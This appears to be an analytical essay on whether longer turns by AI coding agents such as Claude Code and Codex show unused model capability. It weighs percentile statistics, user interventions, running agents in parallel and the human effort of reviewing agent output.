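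A better test would keep the model fixed. If users gradually learn to trust an agent, turns should lengthen even when the model doesn't change. Jellyfish saw no trend like this for Opus 4.6 and concluded that only the newest model was running for longer. This is weak evidence against gradual trust as the main cause. At the previous autumn's pace, two months of growth would have raised the figure from 70 minutes to 100, and the daily values were noisy enough to cover that whole range. The most trusting users may also have been the first to switch to Opus 4.7.

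The effects of product changes are just as hard to separate from those of trust. Anthropic says Claude Code improves daily. If an update made the agent better at summarising long conversations, so that it no longer lost track of its task after half an hour, the longest turns would grow even though the model and users' trust in it stayed the same. That could still be called an overhang, since the model had the ability all along, but users could not have made use of it by trusting the agent more.

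### One turn in a thousand

Anthropic chose the 99.9th percentile because the longest turns come from the most ambitious uses, but very few turns are needed to change this figure a lot. If turn lengths roughly follow a log-normal curve, as they do in TraceLab, a rise in this percentile from 25 to 45 minutes means that the share of turns longer than 25 minutes rose from one in a thousand to about four in a thousand. Nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed. The autumn change therefore affected only a small share of turns, perhaps from a small group of users.

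Many of those turns may have been long because the agent was waiting for other processes to finish. Jellyfish examined 341 of its longest sessions that built new features and looked for explanations in the text of the code changes. Work on servers and APIs often involved waiting for automated builds and tests. Interface work involved waiting for browser tests, and data pipeline work involved waiting for large processing jobs. Work on logins and permissions had the least idle time. A slower test suite would lengthen such turns even if nobody gave the agent more autonomy.

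The output of the longest turns fits this. They averaged 0.40 commits each, about 20 times the 0.02 for turns below the 90th percentile of length. But they lasted at least 94 minutes, while most of the others lasted a minute or two, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute.

A growing user base can also lower the 99.9th percentile. Suppose Claude Code's users doubled in early 2026, and the newcomers sent as many requests as established users but had no long turns. The old 99.8th percentile would become the new 99.9th. If turn lengths followed a log-normal curve with a median of 45 seconds, the figure would fall from 45 minutes to 34. It actually fell only to 42, so newcomers could account for the whole decline, and established users' turns may even have kept getting longer.

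The same reasoning supports Anthropic's argument about the autumn. Newcomers give the agent less latitude on average, so growth in their numbers should have lowered the percentile, yet it rose. A few unusually keen newcomers could still have raised it, because the figure depends on one turn in a thousand. Comparing people who joined in the same month would help show whether this happened, but Anthropic has not published turn lengths that way.

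### Fewer interventions and better results

The evidence from Anthropic's staff avoids some of these problems, because employees are a more stable group than customers. It also makes carelessness a less likely reason that people stopped intervening, because we would expect carelessness to reduce success.

But models improved between August and December, and a better model needs less help. Interventions would have dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 even if people had always stepped in exactly when they had to. In that case, the staff would have been using all the autonomy the model could handle throughout, and there would have been no overhang. The figures show that autonomy and ability rose together, but they don't measure the difference between their levels, which is what an overhang is.

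Claude also sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged which had succeeded. The doubling applies only to the hardest level. If staff learned to describe hard jobs more clearly, or chose hard jobs that suited the agent better, success would rise even if the agent had no unused ability.

Whether the remaining 3.3 interventions show unused capability depends on what would have happened without them. One could test this by copying a project at the moment a user steps in, letting a second agent carry on without the user's message, and checking whether it finishes the job. How often it succeeds would show whether people intervene too much or are right to step in. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

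Anthropic's last piece of evidence, the comparison with METR's five-hour tasks, adds little. A fast enough agent could finish a five-hour task within one of the 42-minute turns, and agents succeed much less often in real work than in tests.

The models probably do have some unused capability, because customers with access to similar models use them far less than OpenAI's staff do. But nobody has measured how much, and the smooth rise of one extreme percentile over one autumn is poor evidence of unused capability.

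### More delegation without longer turns

People can also delegate more without any turn getting longer. If a developer goes from one agent doing 40 one-minute jobs a day to three agents doing 40 each, the total daily run time triples to two hours, but a chart of turn lengths looks the same.

Other measures of delegation have grown far more than turn length. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, according to Johnston and colleagues. Part of this increase comes from the switch from ChatGPT to Codex, which writes much more per request. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the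 tool, according to Anthropic's June study.

### How many agents can one person run?

In the week before 11 June 2026, 67.4% of organisational Codex users and 63.9% of individual users never had two agents running at once. Most of the others never ran more than two at once. Only 10.7% of OpenAI staff ran just one agent at a time.

Axios reports a conflicting figure from OpenAI. On a given day, over 60% of Codex users have at least two tasks running at the same time at some point, up from fewer than half in mid-April. A daily figure should be lower than a weekly one, so the two are further apart than they look. Different definitions may explain this. Johnston and colleagues counted only turns in separate threads that overlapped for more than 30 seconds, while Axios gives no definition, so the study's figures are safer to use.

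OpenAI's researchers have moved much further toward running many agents at once. The share running 8 to 16 rose from 1.4% in May to 24.1% in October, according to the company's November report. In its September report, OpenAI counted the most agents each person ran at once each day, including subagents. If the November figures use the same method, a researcher whose one agent briefly starts nine subagents counts as running ten.

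The length of turns limits how many agents a person can direct by hand. If each turn lasts r minutes and the person needs h minutes to read the result and write the next request, then

agents one person can keep busy = 1 + r / h

If each turn lasts 45 seconds and needs two minutes of the person's attention, one person can keep about 1.4 agents busy. The first agent finishes before the person has dealt with the second, so a second agent adds little. This could be one reason most outside users run a single agent. With the same attention per turn, turns would have to last 14 minutes to keep 8 agents busy and half an hour to keep 16 busy.

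High concurrency is therefore indirect evidence of longer turns, unless subagents or scheduled jobs produce most of it. Run time at OpenAI also suggests longer turns. Agents there work an average of 5.7 workdays, or nearly 46 hours, per researcher per day. If a researcher sends 100 requests a day, each one produces about 27 minutes of work, over six times the average turn in TraceLab. OpenAI has not published its researchers' turn lengths, so it isn't clear how much of this work comes from long runs and how much from many subagents working for a few minutes each.

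### The strain of supervising several agents

The formula assumes a person can divide their attention into two-minute slices all day, but Axios reports that a growing number of power users say supervising several fast-moving agents leaves them "mentally fried". Quentin Rousseau, chief technology officer of the software company Rootly, compared a hard day's ordinary work to running a marathon and managing agents to watching a gripping TV series: "One tires you out and the other keeps you up all night." These anecdotes from enthusiasts don't show how common the problem is or how many agents it takes to cause it.

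Besides switching between jobs, people also have to check the agents' work. In Jellyfish's data, long turns with little human involvement added about 11,800 lines of code on average. A few very large turns may inflate that average, but even a tenth of that code would take more than two minutes to review.

Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford, had Claude Code update an old paper on voting by mail. The agent gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand, and the student found missing data and coding errors. If every run needs an audit like that, running eight agents requires eight audits, and the person checking the work will run out of time long before the agents do.

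### Three ways the gap could develop

Agents could take on more work by running longer, doing more runs in parallel, or working faster while their turns stay short. Each change would look different in the logs.

| Path | Length of turns | Agents per person at once | Human work done per minute of run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | Rises | Flat | Flat |
| More parallel runs | Flat | Rises | Flat |
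| Faster agents | Flat | Flat | Rises |

The most obvious way for the gap to narrow would be for runs to get longer. Evidence of this would be an increase in run length at percentiles well below the 99.9th, such as the 90th, among users who joined at the same time, after subtracting time spent waiting for tools. Claude Code showed no such increase up to February 2026, and the later datasets don't allow the comparison.

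*More parallel runs* would raise daily run time and concurrency without changing the distribution of turn lengths. OpenAI's researchers come closest to this pattern, although their totals suggest that their turns have lengthened too. Most people outside the company had not started running more agents in parallel by June. Measuring this change properly would require separate counts of the agents a person starts and the subagents those agents start, because splitting a job among subagents raises concurrency even when the person is following only one conversation.

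If *faster agents* are the main development, turns could stay at 45 seconds indefinitely while agents do more work in each one, and their length would not indicate how much capability goes unused. Detecting this would require monthly data on how long a person would need to do the requested work and how long the agent ran, both for the same turns. Johnston and colleagues estimated the human time and measured the run time, but published them for different groups of users. Codex users have been making larger requests, which is consistent with faster agents but equally consistent with longer runs.

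Faster models can only partly shorten the long turns, because they don't reduce the time spent waiting for tools. If builds and tests take 24 minutes of a 40-minute turn, a faster model can't bring the turn below 24 minutes unless the builds and tests also get faster.
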